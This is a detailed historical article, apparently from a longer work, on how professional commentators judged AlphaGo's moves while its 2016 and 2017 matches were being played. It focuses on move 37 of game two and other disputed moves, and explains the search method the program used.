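# How professional commentators judged AlphaGo's moves while its matches were being played

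## How professionals judge a Go position, and who commented on AlphaGo's matches

AlphaGo is a computer program that DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players ever, by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to nil in Wuzhen. Professional players explained these games to live audiences in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. They criticized some of AlphaGo's moves as mistakes, but reviewers later judged those moves strong. They often could not say who was winning, though at other times they correctly identified a blunder. Their broadcasts record what experts thought, before anyone knew the result, of a program that turned out to be stronger than they were.

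| Game | Date | AlphaGo's colour | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol, 1 | 9 March 2016 | White | AlphaGo by resignation | 186 |
| Lee Sedol, 2 | 10 March 2016 | Black | AlphaGo by resignation | 211 |
| Lee Sedol, 3 | 12 March 2016 | White | AlphaGo by resignation | 176 |
| Lee Sedol, 4 | 13 March 2016 | Black | Lee by resignation | 180 |
| Lee Sedol, 5 | 15 March 2016 | White | AlphaGo by resignation | 280 |
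| Ke Jie, 1 | 23 May 2017 | White | AlphaGo by half a point | 289 |
| Ke Jie, 2 | 25 May 2017 | Black | AlphaGo by resignation | 155 |
| Ke Jie, 3 | 27 May 2017 | Black | AlphaGo by resignation | 209 |

### The rules, and how to read a game record

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move, but a player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes", cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. In a position called ko, the players could recapture a single stone forever, so a player must move elsewhere before retaking. In a ko fight, each side therefore looks for threats, which are moves elsewhere that the opponent would lose too much by ignoring.

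The winner is the player who controls more of the board. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the official page of the Seoul match, specifies Chinese rules, under which players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point those stones surround (their territory). Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called komi. In Seoul the komi was 7.5, and the half point rules out a draw. A player who sees no way to win normally resigns before the count. Seven of the eight games ended in resignation, so a commentator's estimate of the margin can be compared with an official score in only one game.

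Game records number both players' moves in one sequence, so Black has the odd numbers and White the even ones. A letter gives the column, counting from the left and skipping I, and a number gives the row, counting from the bottom. In game two against Lee, White's move 36 was at Q11, towards the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo replied with move 37 at P10. This was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it down towards the edge.

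Professional Go ranks run from 1 dan (1p) to 9 dan (9p), the highest. Amateurs have a separate dan scale, and an amateur 4 dan is much weaker than a 4p.

### How a professional judges a position

Counting is the most concrete part of judging a position. Suppose a commentator finds 62 points of safe territory for Black and 50 for White. Komi raises White's total to 57.5, so Black has a point lead of 4.5, the margin by which Black would win if nothing else changed. But suppose one side of the board is still open, and the commentator expects White to come out of it five points better off than Black. That estimate alone puts White ahead by half a point, although the safe territory is the same.

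Professionals differ on those estimates. To value an open area, a player can imagine the result if Black moves there first, then the result if White does, and choose a value in between, allowing for who is likely to get there first. This works tolerably late in the game, when the open areas are small. It works less well in the opening, when there is almost no secure territory. A wall of stones facing the centre surrounds nothing yet, but it will help its owner in every fight nearby. Players call this influence, and nobody has an exact way to convert it into points. A weak group is even harder to value, because whether it lives or dies may change the count by dozens of points.

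Professionals use two other skills to make the estimate. One is recognizing shape. They have learned from thousands of games, and they know the standard corner sequences, the efficient and clumsy ways to connect stones, and the tesuji (skilful local moves, often parts of patterns that students learn by heart). This knowledge lets them discard nearly all of the legal moves at a glance, which no one could do by calculation. But it can also make an unfamiliar move look wrong before they have examined it.

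The other skill is reading, which means playing out a sequence of moves and replies in the head until the result is clear enough to judge. Players use it to test the moves that shape suggests and to find aji, the possibilities left in a position that may become useful later. Careful players avoid giving up aji without getting something in return. When professionals call a move slack, they mean that it seems to gain fewer points than another available move, a judgment that depends on all the counting and guessing described above.

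### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's method had counterparts to shape, judgement and reading, but it produced a different kind of number. DeepMind described the method in *Nature* in January 2016, as used by the version that played in October 2015.

A policy network, which stands in for the sense of shape, takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games on KGS, an internet Go server. DeepMind then improved the program's play using the results of many games it played against copies of itself. A value network, which stands in for positional judgement, takes a position and returns a win rate, the probability that a given side will win from there. Andy Okun, reporting from Wuzhen in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*, wrote that the versions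 that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016 each had both networks.

Tree search takes the place of reading. The program looks ahead through possible sequences thousands of times, and at each step of each pass it follows the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. At first *P* dominates, so the search mostly tries moves that look natural. As *N* grows, the bonus shrinks and *Q* matters more. A move with a low *P* gets few early visits, but if those visits return good evaluations, *Q* rises and the search goes back to it. To evaluate a new position, the 2015 version averaged the value network's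 estimate and the result of one very fast playout to the end of the game. When the time for the move was up, AlphaGo played the candidate the search had visited most.

In that version the probabilities *P* came from the network trained on human games, so the search began, roughly, with moves a strong human might consider and turned to others when they evaluated better. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said AlphaGo's speed in Seoul was 10,000 positions a second, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). By 2017 the human starting point mattered less. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, told an audience in Wuzhen that the version then playing Ke Jie had learned entirely from games that earlier versions had played against themselves, according to the American Go E-Journal.

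AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, whatever the margin, whereas a professional thinks largely in points. This procedure did not count territory for its own sake, and it gave a move and a win rate but no reason that anyone could read out on air.

### What a live commentator had to work with

Each player in Seoul had two hours, followed by three 60-second periods of overtime, called byo-yomi. A player who took longer than 60 seconds over a move in overtime lost one period. Google reported that in game one AlphaGo used almost all of its time and Lee had nearly half an hour left. That makes about three and a half hours for 186 moves, or a little over a minute per move, though Lee once thought for more than ten minutes over a single reply. He went into byo-yomi in the remaining four games. Overtime tends to come late in the game, when an exact count would be most useful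 to the audience, but a player then has at most a minute or so per move, which leaves little time to make one. In Wuzhen each player had three hours and five 60-second periods, which allowed only somewhat more time.

Commentators analyze moves on a demonstration board, where they lay out sequences that might follow and then clear them away to catch up with the game. Much of what they say about a move is therefore provisional, and some of it concerns positions that never arose. They also have to keep their audience in mind. After the match, a user named daal asked fellow players on the forum Life in 19x19 about the broadcasts, in a thread titled *Whad did you think of the Sedol-AlphaGo commentaries*, and about a dozen replied. Sennahoj complained that Chris Garlock, the host of DeepMind's stream, kept interrupting his professional partner to welcome new viewers and update the demonstration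 board. Kirby found more talk than variations on DeepMind's stream and the most variations on the Korean channel Baduk TV, but thought DeepMind's balance was right for viewers who might not know Go. A dozen forum posts are weak evidence about such a large audience, but they suggest that streams should be compared with some care, because a remark made to beginners between two explanations of the rules may be looser than the same professional's considered opinion.

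The commentators also judged positions without AlphaGo's estimated win rate, which DeepMind's team could see during play. The professionals on air had only the board, the clock and what Hassabis posted on Twitter.

### The broadcasts

DeepMind's English stream on YouTube paired Garlock, managing editor of the American Go Association's *E-Journal* and an amateur 3 dan, with Michael Redmond, an American 9p. The stream began half an hour before each game. According to the British Go Association, the audience for game one peaked at 99,896 at 07:31 GMT, three and a half hours after the start, and more than 80,000 people watched game two.

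The American Go Association ran a second English stream, with Kim Myungwan (9p) and Andrew Jackson, a strong amateur. A notice in the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* pages describes Kim as a Korean professional who lives and teaches in Los Angeles. Guests sometimes joined or replaced him. The posters in daal's thread mention the professionals Cho Hye-yeon, in game three, and Lee Hajin. Robert Jasiek, who followed both English streams, thought that strong amateurs could learn more from Kim than from Redmond, but also that Kim did not know well how Go programs think. Another poster, Monadology, also preferred this stream, but complained mainly that it always started an hour late and that the commentators then worked through old moves while the real game continued. Kim's remarks about an opening move are therefore not always first reactions, since he could make them long after the move,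 with later moves already on the board.

David Ormerod and An Younggil (8p) also published written reports on the website Go Game Guru, typically within a day of the game. Unlike live commentators, they knew how the game had ended when they wrote.

In Korea, Baduk TV carried the match, and the general broadcaster KBS suspended its normal programmes for game five. Google's daily updates quote a Korean commentator for each game from the second on: Yoo Changhyuk (9p), Lee Hyunwook (8p), Song Taegon (9p) and Kim Seongryong (9p). The updates don't specify which channel each was on, and the quoted comments are judgements made after each game.

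Gu Li commented on game one for the Chinese internet company Tencent, and Ke Jie, who later played AlphaGo himself, did so for its competitor LeTV. Both were among China's leading 9-dan players. Over 60 million Chinese viewers watched that game, according to Haikara, who covered the match for the University of Toronto. Google gave a vaguer figure of tens of millions watching live streams in China, and reported 200 million page views for the match's hashtag on the social network Weibo. The Chinese total seems to count everyone who tuned in, while the YouTube peak counts people watching at one moment, so the two are hard to compare. Even so, the Chinese audience was clearly far larger than the English one, though most Western accounts of the match quote the English commentary.

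A poster called oren in daal's thread lists Japanese coverage on Niconico, a video site where various professionals took part in partly interactive broadcasts, and on Igo Premium, which had a different top professional for each game, including Ishida, Takao and O Meien.

The English team for the 2017 match was larger. Garlock (2017), in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*, names Redmond, Lee Hajin (4p, whom he calls Hajin Lee), Stephanie Yin (1p) and Jackson, now an amateur 4 dan. On instructions from the authorities, Chinese state television dropped its planned live broadcast and several websites lost their streams. The official broadcast was on YouTube, which China blocks. Zhejiang TV still covered the match, and on the forum thread *Alphago at Future of Go Summit*, a user in Hong Kong, tchan001, posted links to two live broadcasts in Chinese. Even so, the record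 of live professional comment from Wuzhen relies more on English than the record from Seoul does.

### What the Fan Hui games had led professionals to expect

Before March 2016, professionals had little to judge AlphaGo by except its October 2015 games against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional. They played in private at DeepMind's London headquarters, with no live broadcast, and DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016. AlphaGo won all five formal games, but Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. Experts who studied the game records found errors in AlphaGo's play, particularly a lack of attention to the whole board.

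Opinions of AlphaGo's level varied. Lee Sedol placed it at the top of the amateur ranks and thought he could give it a handicap of one or two stones, meaning extra stones on the board at the start. Ke Jie put it close to professional strength, and Shi Yue, another leading Chinese player, thought it was already there. None of these estimates suggested a threat to Lee Sedol, who predicted he would win by a landslide. Hajin Lee was unusual in calling the match even.

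These were reasonable readings of the games the professionals had, but they had no measure of the effect of five more months of training. DeepMind knew only a little more. Internal tests had given the team some confidence, but Chris Maddison, one of its members, told Haikara that the Fan Hui games were their reference point and that "we didn't know its ability now" against a player of Lee's class.

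The expectation affects how commentators interpret a move that no professional would choose. They have some reason to look for a hidden point in it if a strong player made it, but they would naturally take it for another error if it came from a program that had made visible errors five months earlier.

By May 2017 that explanation had become much less convincing. The new version had won 60 straight online games against top professionals around the turn of the year, including three against Ke Jie, and commentators had had months to study them. The American Go E-Journal's *World #1 Ke Jie 9P to take on AlphaGo in China* (2017) noted that Redmond and Jennie Shen (2p) had published nine video commentaries on those games by 10 April, with more to follow each week.

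## Move 37 of game two as it was judged live

Near the end of the first hour of game two, on 10 March 2016, Lee Sedol placed a white stone at Q11 and AlphaGo answered with the shoulder hit at P10. It became the best-known move of either match. People who watched it have described it many times since, and their accounts are tidier than what people said that day.

### The trade that the move offered

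Players count lines from the nearest edge of the board. Q11 is on the fourth line from the right, which puts P10 on the fifth, and that one extra line made the move look wrong. Robbins (2026), in *Language Has Two Parameters*, sums up the convention: stones on the third line secure territory, stones on the fourth build influence towards the centre, and a shoulder hit is a standard reducing move at those heights but bad play on the fifth line. Robbins is writing about language and uses Go only as an example. But DeepMind's David Silver stated the same rule in a 2020 interview that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI Finds A Way*. Go players learn from a very young age, he said, that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. (Both count the line of the new stone. Some players name the same move by the stone it attacks, and call it a shoulder hit against the fourth line.)

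The convention comes from the trade that a shoulder hit offers. The opponent can push along underneath and take solid territory along the edge, while the player who made the hit gets a row of stones facing the centre. Each pushing stone has two empty points behind it on the third line and three on the fourth. As a rough measure of what the extra line is worth, the outer three lines contain 192 of the board's 361 points and leave 169 for the centre, while the outer four contain 240 and leave only 121. Territory in the centre is also harder to enclose, because no edge of the board closes off any side of it.

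The convention had exceptions. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a thread that emeraldemon started on the forum Life in 19x19, Robert Jasiek pointed out that Takemiya, a Japanese 9p, had played reducing moves as high as the sixth line. When building a very large centre, Takemiya had also answered a corner stone on the 4-4 point with a fifth-line shoulder hit at 5-5. Jasiek thought Takemiya would approve of P10. The idea therefore had some professional precedent, though Jasiek drew it from one player's unusual style.

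White's most obvious reply was Q10, which would have run underneath the new stone at P10 and firmed up the right side. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from the days between games two and three, records that its writer, watching live, first took P10 for a beginner's move because it invited that reply. But the stone also faced the centre and the upper side, and Lee chose P11 instead, to protect the top. According to the same post, Black forced White's boundary on part of the right side back two lines in the endgame, to the second-line points from S10 to S7. White therefore did not keep everything the shoulder hit had seemed to concede.

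Fan Hui later explained the trade in a written commentary, which Plaat (2026) quotes at length in *Learning to Play*. He wrote that P10 and Black's stones on the lower side together created potential all across the centre. The move helped White make territory on the right, but White was already so well placed there that Black lost little by giving up the chance to invade. Fan still thought a player should be reluctant to hand over fourth-line territory.

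*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a post written on the day of the game, gave another explanation, based on AlphaGo's previous moves. At move 15 AlphaGo had played a peep (a move that threatens to cut the opponent's stones apart) much earlier than players usually do, and without first extending along the bottom. It added another stone at move 29. Kierulf thought the shoulder hit made this whole odd sequence work, and Black even ended up with 10 points of territory there. He already knew who had won, and he had watched Redmond's commentary during the game and Kim Myungwan's afterwards, so his explanation may owe something to theirs.

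### What people said while the game was on

A professional can find a move surprising without thinking it bad, or can admit to not knowing how good it is. Retellings often turn these reactions into a claim that the experts called move 37 a mistake. The table lists the reactions separately and includes that of Lucas Baker, who explained the games to colleagues in DeepMind's London office.

| Commentator | Surprised? | Unable to judge it? | Thought it wrong? | Later view |
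|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Redmond | Yes | At first | Suspected a relay error, then named a "more normal" move | Praised the opening after the game |
| Chris Garlock | Yes | At first | Apparently said "mistake", perhaps meaning the relay | No separate verdict on the move |
| Kim Myungwan | First reaction unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Around move 150, found almost no fault with Lee's play |
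| Yoo Changhyuk | First reaction unreported | Unreported | Unreported | After the game, blamed Lee's errors in overtime |
| Gu Li and other Chinese professionals | Reportedly laughed, if the report concerns this move | No | Rated the move below top level | Gu Li worked on the commentary published in September |
| Fan Hui | Yes | Yes, though he approved of its direction | No | Delighted before the game was over |
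| Lucas Baker | Yes | For an hour or two | No | Unreported |

According to the post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Redmond first suspected a transmission error. Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, relayed moves between the program and the real board, as the British Go Association describes, so a mistake in relaying could also have put an odd stone on the broadcast. Redmond then said that P7 would have been a more normal move. The post explains that P7 would have supported Black's stones in the lower right and prepared to contest White's side by way of R8.

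One of the two hosts called P10 "a very surprising move", and the other said with a chuckle, "I thought it was a mistake." Reports of the exchange don't name the speakers, but they describe the first as a very talented player, which suggests that he was Redmond and the second was Garlock. The second remark is a likely source of the claim that the commentators condemned the move. But Redmond had thought the stone was a relay error, and Garlock may well have meant the same thing. Even if he meant that AlphaGo had blundered, he was an amateur 3 dan reacting within moments, and he said it in the past tense. Neither host could yet say how good the move was. Redmond's only reported criticism was that P7 would be more normal, which doesn't necessarily mean it would be better.

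At the press conference several hours later, when he knew the result, Redmond praised AlphaGo's play. According to the British Go Association, he said that it had played some innovative and dangerous-looking moves and had made them work, and Google quoted him on the great beauty of the opening. Neither remark singles out move 37, but his fuller account in the American Go E-Journal mentions it as a move that "really took me by surprise". In the same account, he said that AlphaGo's opening against Fan Hui had struck him as too orthodox and too simple for Black, who needs to play faster or more aggressively to make up for the large komi. He was therefore glad to see it play unconventionally and put pressure on Lee from the start of game two, and this preference for bolder openings perhaps made him quicker than most to accept a strange move.

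Much less survives of what Kim Myungwan said on the American Go Association's stream. A poster called Shenoute, who tuned in around move 150, reported hearing Kim say that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a ko at the top. Kim was talking about Lee's play, but his remark has some bearing on P10. If Lee had made almost no mistakes and the commentators still could not say who was winning, AlphaGo's fifth-line shoulder hit more than a hundred moves earlier can't have been a serious error.

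There is even less evidence from Korean commentators. In the comment that Google published after the game, Yoo Changhyuk did not mention move 37. He said that Lee had played safe, unlike the day before, when he had played difficult moves, and had then lost because of mistakes in overtime. Korean commentators may have said a great deal about the shoulder hit during the game.

The most dismissive reaction was from China and was reported second-hand. In the same forum post, Shenoute recalled seeing comments about a move that had made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh and call it "4-5p level" (4 or 5 dan professional), and asked whether this was the shoulder hit. A dated copy of *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* (2016) places the thread on 10 March. The next person to take up the question, a poster called mumps, did not answer it but treated the guess as fact, writing that Gu Li and the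 others might have to re-evaluate their criticism of "that move". If the guess was right, a group of leading professionals did think poorly of move 37 at the time, although their rating was a put-down that fell well short of calling it a blunder.

Fan Hui, who was watching in the hotel, had an advantage over everyone on air because he had spent months playing against AlphaGo as an adviser to DeepMind. After AlphaGo had won, he told a reporter that the move had seemed odd to him for about ten seconds, until he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. He said that it was not a human move and that he had never seen a human play it, and he kept calling it beautiful. He was less assured in the notes he made on first seeing the move. As Plaat reproduces them, they begin "Here?! This goes beyond my understanding". He then wrote that the move was heading in the right direction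 and had nothing wrong with it globally. He added that a human would never dare to play it because its value was too difficult to estimate.

The two versions are compatible. Fan seems to have quickly understood the stone's purpose without being able to say how good the move was. He remembered going from confusion to shock to delight during the game, which makes him the only expert known to have come round to the move before the result was in. He also had the strongest reason to trust AlphaGo. The notes appeared in print only in September 2016, in commentaries he prepared with the 9-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). The commentary says the move is sure to go down in Go history, and one of the players who helped prepare it had supposedly laughed at the move.

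Lucas Baker was narrating the game in London when AlphaGo played the move. Marc Lanctot, a colleague who was in the room, recalls in the account that Dharna and colleagues published that Baker paused, spent some time trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it, and said he would not expect to see it in a human game. The group discussed what AlphaGo's plan might be for the next hour or two. Baker knew both Go and the technology behind the program, but he could not say whether the move was good, and he never calls it a mistake in Lanctot's account.

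### How long Lee thought

According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Lee had 95 minutes left when AlphaGo played P10, and he took more than 15 of them to reply. Other accounts, including Plaat's, say nearly 15 minutes. Both figures could be right if the longer one includes the time Lee spent away from the board while his clock ran. One report from the hotel counts its "nearly 15 minutes" from his return.

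Accounts differ on when Lee left the room. In the version that spread at once, he saw the move, stood up and walked out, and one of the English commentators supposed that he "had to go wash his face or something". Fan Hui wrote that Lee had already gone out to smoke before AlphaGo moved. When Lee came back and saw the stone, he stared blankly at the board, smiled, sat down and began to think, and his expression grew more serious the longer he thought. Fan's version is probably right. It is more specific, he was in the building, and it explains how the other version arose, because viewers saw a shocking move and an empty chair and assumed that Lee had left because of the move. The commentator's "or something" shows that he was guessing too. By August 2017, one retelling had Lee turning pale and leaving the room for a full fifteen minutes, which confuses the time he spent thinking with the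 time he was away.

Lee spent about 15 minutes, roughly a sixth of his remaining time, on his reply to move 37. Losing that time may have hurt him more than the move's effect on the board. He played the last quarter of the game in overtime, when *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes him stumbling for lack of time and when Yoo thought he made the mistakes that lost the game. The post compares the effect on Lee to Garry Kasparov's 1997 chess match against the computer Deep Blue, in which, by the writer's analysis, Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form. It is unclear how much of Lee's trouble came from those 15 minutes, since he also went into overtime in games three, four and five.

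### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the match Google announced that, "based on our data", move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The estimate is therefore DeepMind's own. It is almost certainly the probability that the policy network assigned to the move when predicting what a human would play in that position, rather than a count of how often people play such a move.

The network had learned from games on an internet server, so its estimate of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play move 37 describes players like the ones there. In Robbins's retelling, the figure has become the probability that a human professional would play the move, and professionals are a smaller and stronger group. The British Go Association's notes from the press conference go further, with an unattributed remark that the move "would never be played by a human player". But Google gave the same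 figure for a move that Lee did play, move 78 in game four, three days after move 37. The repetition also suggests that the number is rounded to an order of magnitude.

A policy network gives a low probability to any move that people rarely play, whether good or bad, so the figure doesn't measure how good the move was. With 36 stones on the board there were 325 empty points, so someone choosing among them at random would have picked P10 about 30 times as often as the network predicted a human would. The same is true of many other points, most of them terrible. AlphaGo must have chosen P10 because of its evaluations of the positions that followed.

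The search formula shows how such an unlikely move could still get a hearing, through the bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$. Suppose that the network gave P10 a probability *P* of 0.0001 and some natural-looking rival 0.3. At the start the rival's bonus was 3,000 times as large. The two become equal once the search has tried the rival 2,999 times and P10 not at all:

$$\frac{0.3}{1+2999} = \frac{0.0001}{1+0} = 0.0001.$$

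The 2,999 tries take about 0.3 seconds at 10,000 positions a second, the speed that Hassabis gave. The rival's probability in this example is invented, several rivals would share the visits, and a high average evaluation *Q* for any of them would delay P10 further. Still, AlphaGo often had a minute or more for a move, so good evaluations could overcome a prior as low as 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo's own network rated P10 as a move that people would hardly ever play, but the search used that rating only as a reason to spend less effort on it. AlphaGo had no estimate of how an audience would react, and it gained nothing by surprising one. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) is therefore partly right but too dramatic when it says that the machine "knew" the move would make no sense to the people in the hotel and played it anyway.

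Fan Hui examined the data at DeepMind after the match and found that AlphaGo had not been considering move 37 a few moves earlier and had predicted something different. It found the shoulder hit only after White played 36. This is partly unremarkable, because White 36 was the stone at Q11, and P10 could not be a shoulder hit until that stone was on the board. To consider the move earlier, the search would have had to predict Q11. But the finding does limit what one can read into Kierulf's account, in which moves 15, 29 and 37 fit together so well. AlphaGo seems to have found a use for its earlier stones when the chance came, without having placed them to prepare for P10.

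### Later recollections beside the record

Silver's account in 2020 begins with the shock among Go players, some of whom "thought that maybe the operator had made a mistake". Evidence from 2016 supports this. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* attributed that suspicion to Redmond within days, and Fan wrote in his September commentary that many players thought the stone had been put in the wrong place. On the forum, a poster called Krama had joked about Huang realizing mid-game that he had misplaced a stone.

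Silver also said that the move "broke every rule that Go players are taught". It did break the convention about lines, but Fan, even in his first confusion, saw nothing globally wrong with it, and Jasiek could name a famous professional who had played in a similar spirit. There is weaker support for Silver's claim that P10 made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. The British Go Association said that move 37 was "apparently" the turning point, but Yoo blamed the later errors. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says that P10 did not win the game, citing an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Later evidence nevertheless favours the move itself. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that the Go program KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

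Lee's own words have also taken on a different meaning. At the press conference he said that he had been surprised the day before and was now speechless, explaining that he had never felt he was leading at any point in the game. Plaat's book captions the board position "'Speechless' move 37", which applies his remark about four hours of play to one move.

Lanctot's recollection is the latest, published ten years after the match, and no other account of that room is available to check it against. But his claims are modest. He remembers Baker pausing and a long spell of uncertainty, and he admits that many of those present could tell that something unexpected had happened but could not explain it. He doubts that he grasped how unexpected the move was until he saw the public reaction, when Go experts discussed it, newspapers covered it, and people printed it on T-shirts.

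## Other AlphaGo moves questioned live in games one to three

*The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016), published on the day of game two, reported that AlphaGo had made surprise moves that many commentators suspected were errors, but that later turned out to give the program an advantage. The article names neither the moves nor the commentators. Several other moves from the first three games have since been cited alongside move 37 as examples, but some of them drew admiration at once, and others drew comments only in reports that professionals wrote after the result. Professional criticism made during the games survives for only two passages of play, both in game two, and for one of them nobody recorded who the critics were.

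### Game one: the invasion at R10

By move 100 of game one, Lee, playing Black, had a loose line of stones down the right side, with a gap between R8 and Q11. At move 102, AlphaGo played inside the gap at R10. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before answering at Q10. Kim Seongryong, a Korean 9-dan professional, said Lee seemed stunned by the strength of the move. A Korean newspaper reported the remark, which Kim may have made either on air or after the game.

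Nothing suggests that Kim, or any other professional, took White 102 for a mistake. Uberdude, a British amateur 4 dan, called the invasion "spectacular" during the game, in the game-one companion to emeraldemon's thread on the forum Life in 19x19. Another poster there shared a picture of the moment with the file name "Jaw Dropping Move". Kim Myungwan was still surprised when Lee resigned, telling viewers of the American Go Association's stream, "Oh my god, I can't believe this," according to Quartz's *Robots 1, Humans 0*.

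White 102 also changed one viewer's opinion of an earlier move. At move 94 AlphaGo had played M2, near the bottom edge, which looked like the sort of small gain that players leave for the endgame. Joaz Banbeck, who was trying to predict the moves with a group in a San Diego coffeehouse, posted that White had started the endgame and that the group supposed AlphaGo thought it had won. Uberdude replied that there was still plenty of fighting to come. He then edited his post because, with a white stone at R10, he now saw M2 as a very skilled move that prepared an attack on Black's corner stone at Q3. White could try to kill that stone with O2 if Black gave way further up the side. David Ormerod's written report later identified move 129, at P6 in the fight over the same corner, as Lee's losing move, so Uberdude was probably right to focus on that corner.

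### The move that Lee said no human would have played

After game one Lee said that AlphaGo's early strategy had been excellent and that it had also made one unusual move no human player would have made. No account of the remark gives a move number, but White 102 is the most likely candidate. Lee mentioned the move separately from the early strategy, which suggests that it came later, and he is not known to have taken as long to reply to any other move in the game. White 32 at J17 may be an example of the early strategy. Gwak (2016) picks it out in *Match of the Century, Sedol Lee vs AlphaGo* because it cut Lee's stones on the upper side and led him to give up playing there.

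White 102 is only a reasonable guess at the move Lee meant. An invasion between two loosely placed stones is a familiar idea, however well AlphaGo timed it, and Uberdude quickly appreciated it. The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* also reported several moves that surprised Lee, so he could have meant another one. He might even have meant a weak move, such as the solid stone AlphaGo added at G13, next to one it already had. Ormerod dated Lee's recovery in the game from the next move, 81.

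### The corner move at C17

The fight that began at R10 spread up the right side and ended with AlphaGo free to play elsewhere. At move 116 it played C17 in the upper left, where White already had stones at D16 and C14 and Black had one at F17. The usual way to protect such a corner is the "iron pillar", a stone at D17 that extends solidly from D16 towards the edge.

An amateur 5 dan, mitsun, described Redmond's live reaction in emeraldemon's thread on the day of game two. According to mitsun, Redmond had expected the iron pillar but attached no importance to the small difference when AlphaGo played C17 instead. He also seemed to think it was the right moment to defend the corner.

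Harsher criticism appeared off air, in the same thread. Seigenblues, an amateur 4 dan, wrote that a few professionals had privately told him how distracting Aja Huang must be for Lee, because Huang's emotions as he placed AlphaGo's stones did not fit the position on the board. His example was C17, which Huang had smacked down with obvious excitement, "although the move itself is not a good one". It is unclear from the post whether that judgment was the professionals' or his own.

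Uberdude asked what was wrong with C17, then argued that it might leave Black with fewer ko threats than the iron pillar would and might weaken any later black move on the left side. That could explain why Lee had played elsewhere at move 147, when Uberdude had expected him to try C13. AlphaGo took the left side three moves later, at C11. Uberdude wrote that the program was a genius if it had foreseen this at move 116, but added, "or am I reading too much into it?"

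He was right to ask. Uberdude recalled that before the match, Kim Myungwan had criticized AlphaGo's poor use of aji in its October games. After AlphaGo had beaten Lee twice, a strong amateur was willing to credit it with a thirty-move plan because one stone stood a single point away from the standard position. Someone who trusts the program that much will rarely mistake a good move for an error, but could easily find depth in an ordinary move. Mitsun thought C17 was good and claimed nothing more.

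Very little of what Gu Li and Ke Jie said about individual moves in game one reached English-language accounts.

### Game two: the early peep

AlphaGo played Black in game two. Lee had white stones at R4 and R6 in the lower right, with R5 empty between them. At move 15 AlphaGo played a peep at Q5, and Lee connected at R5. Kierulf thought the peep made sense in light of the later shoulder hit.

The exchange has an obvious drawback for Black. Before it, Black might at some point have cut at R5 or used the threat of cutting in an attack on the right side. Afterwards White's stones are solidly connected and that aji is gone. In return, Black gets one extra stone facing the centre. In a comment under *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), a video in which Redmond and Garlock went back over game two, one viewer suggested that older masters had disliked this peep because they had only considered it after Black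 had extended along the lower side. By then Black's group is already strong and gains too little from another stone to make up for the lost aji. AlphaGo played the peep before extending, when the extra strength was worth more.

This objection concerns a pattern that professionals already knew, and the viewer raised it four years after the match. No known account describes a commentator condemning Black 15 on air. Lee may have responded to the move in game four, which began with the same eleven moves, again with Lee as White. He played move 12 at Q5, the point AlphaGo had used for the peep. He may simply have wanted a different game, but the choice would also make sense if he thought the exchange had helped Black.

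### Takao on the lower-side fight

The clearest professional criticism made during play came from Takao Shinji 9p in Japan, who was commenting on the subscription channel Igo Premium during a fight in the lower left between moves 41 and 60. Lee, playing White, cut at E5 with move 48. His stones along the bottom ended up safe, while a string of AlphaGo's black stones from D5 to F8 was cut off from its other stones on the lower side. Takao said that the result clearly favoured White and that he found it hard to see what AlphaGo was trying to accomplish.

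The source is a viewer called decidrophob, who described Takao's commentary in a comment under *AlphaGo to Zero*. After four years, decidrophob could have remembered Takao's remarks as sharper than they were, but the account is specific, and decidrophob had shared Takao's opinion and so had no reason to make him look bad. Both thought Black had built a heavy group (one too large to give up and awkward to defend) and gained almost nothing in return.

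The disagreement is about how to value that string of stones. If White can attack it, Black will lose points elsewhere while running to safety, but if it is secure, it becomes thickness, a strong wall with influence over the rest of the board. In the 2020 video and in a book, Redmond said that Black could squeeze White's stones from the centre, which is the explanation decidrophob eventually found most convincing. Lee may have misjudged the position as well. As decidrophob understood it, Lee's first regret when he reviewed the game was cutting at E5 instead of playing F4, and he had probably cut because he thought it was clearly better for White. Nobody has reported that Takao changed his mind before the game ended.

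### Kim Myungwan's test at D14

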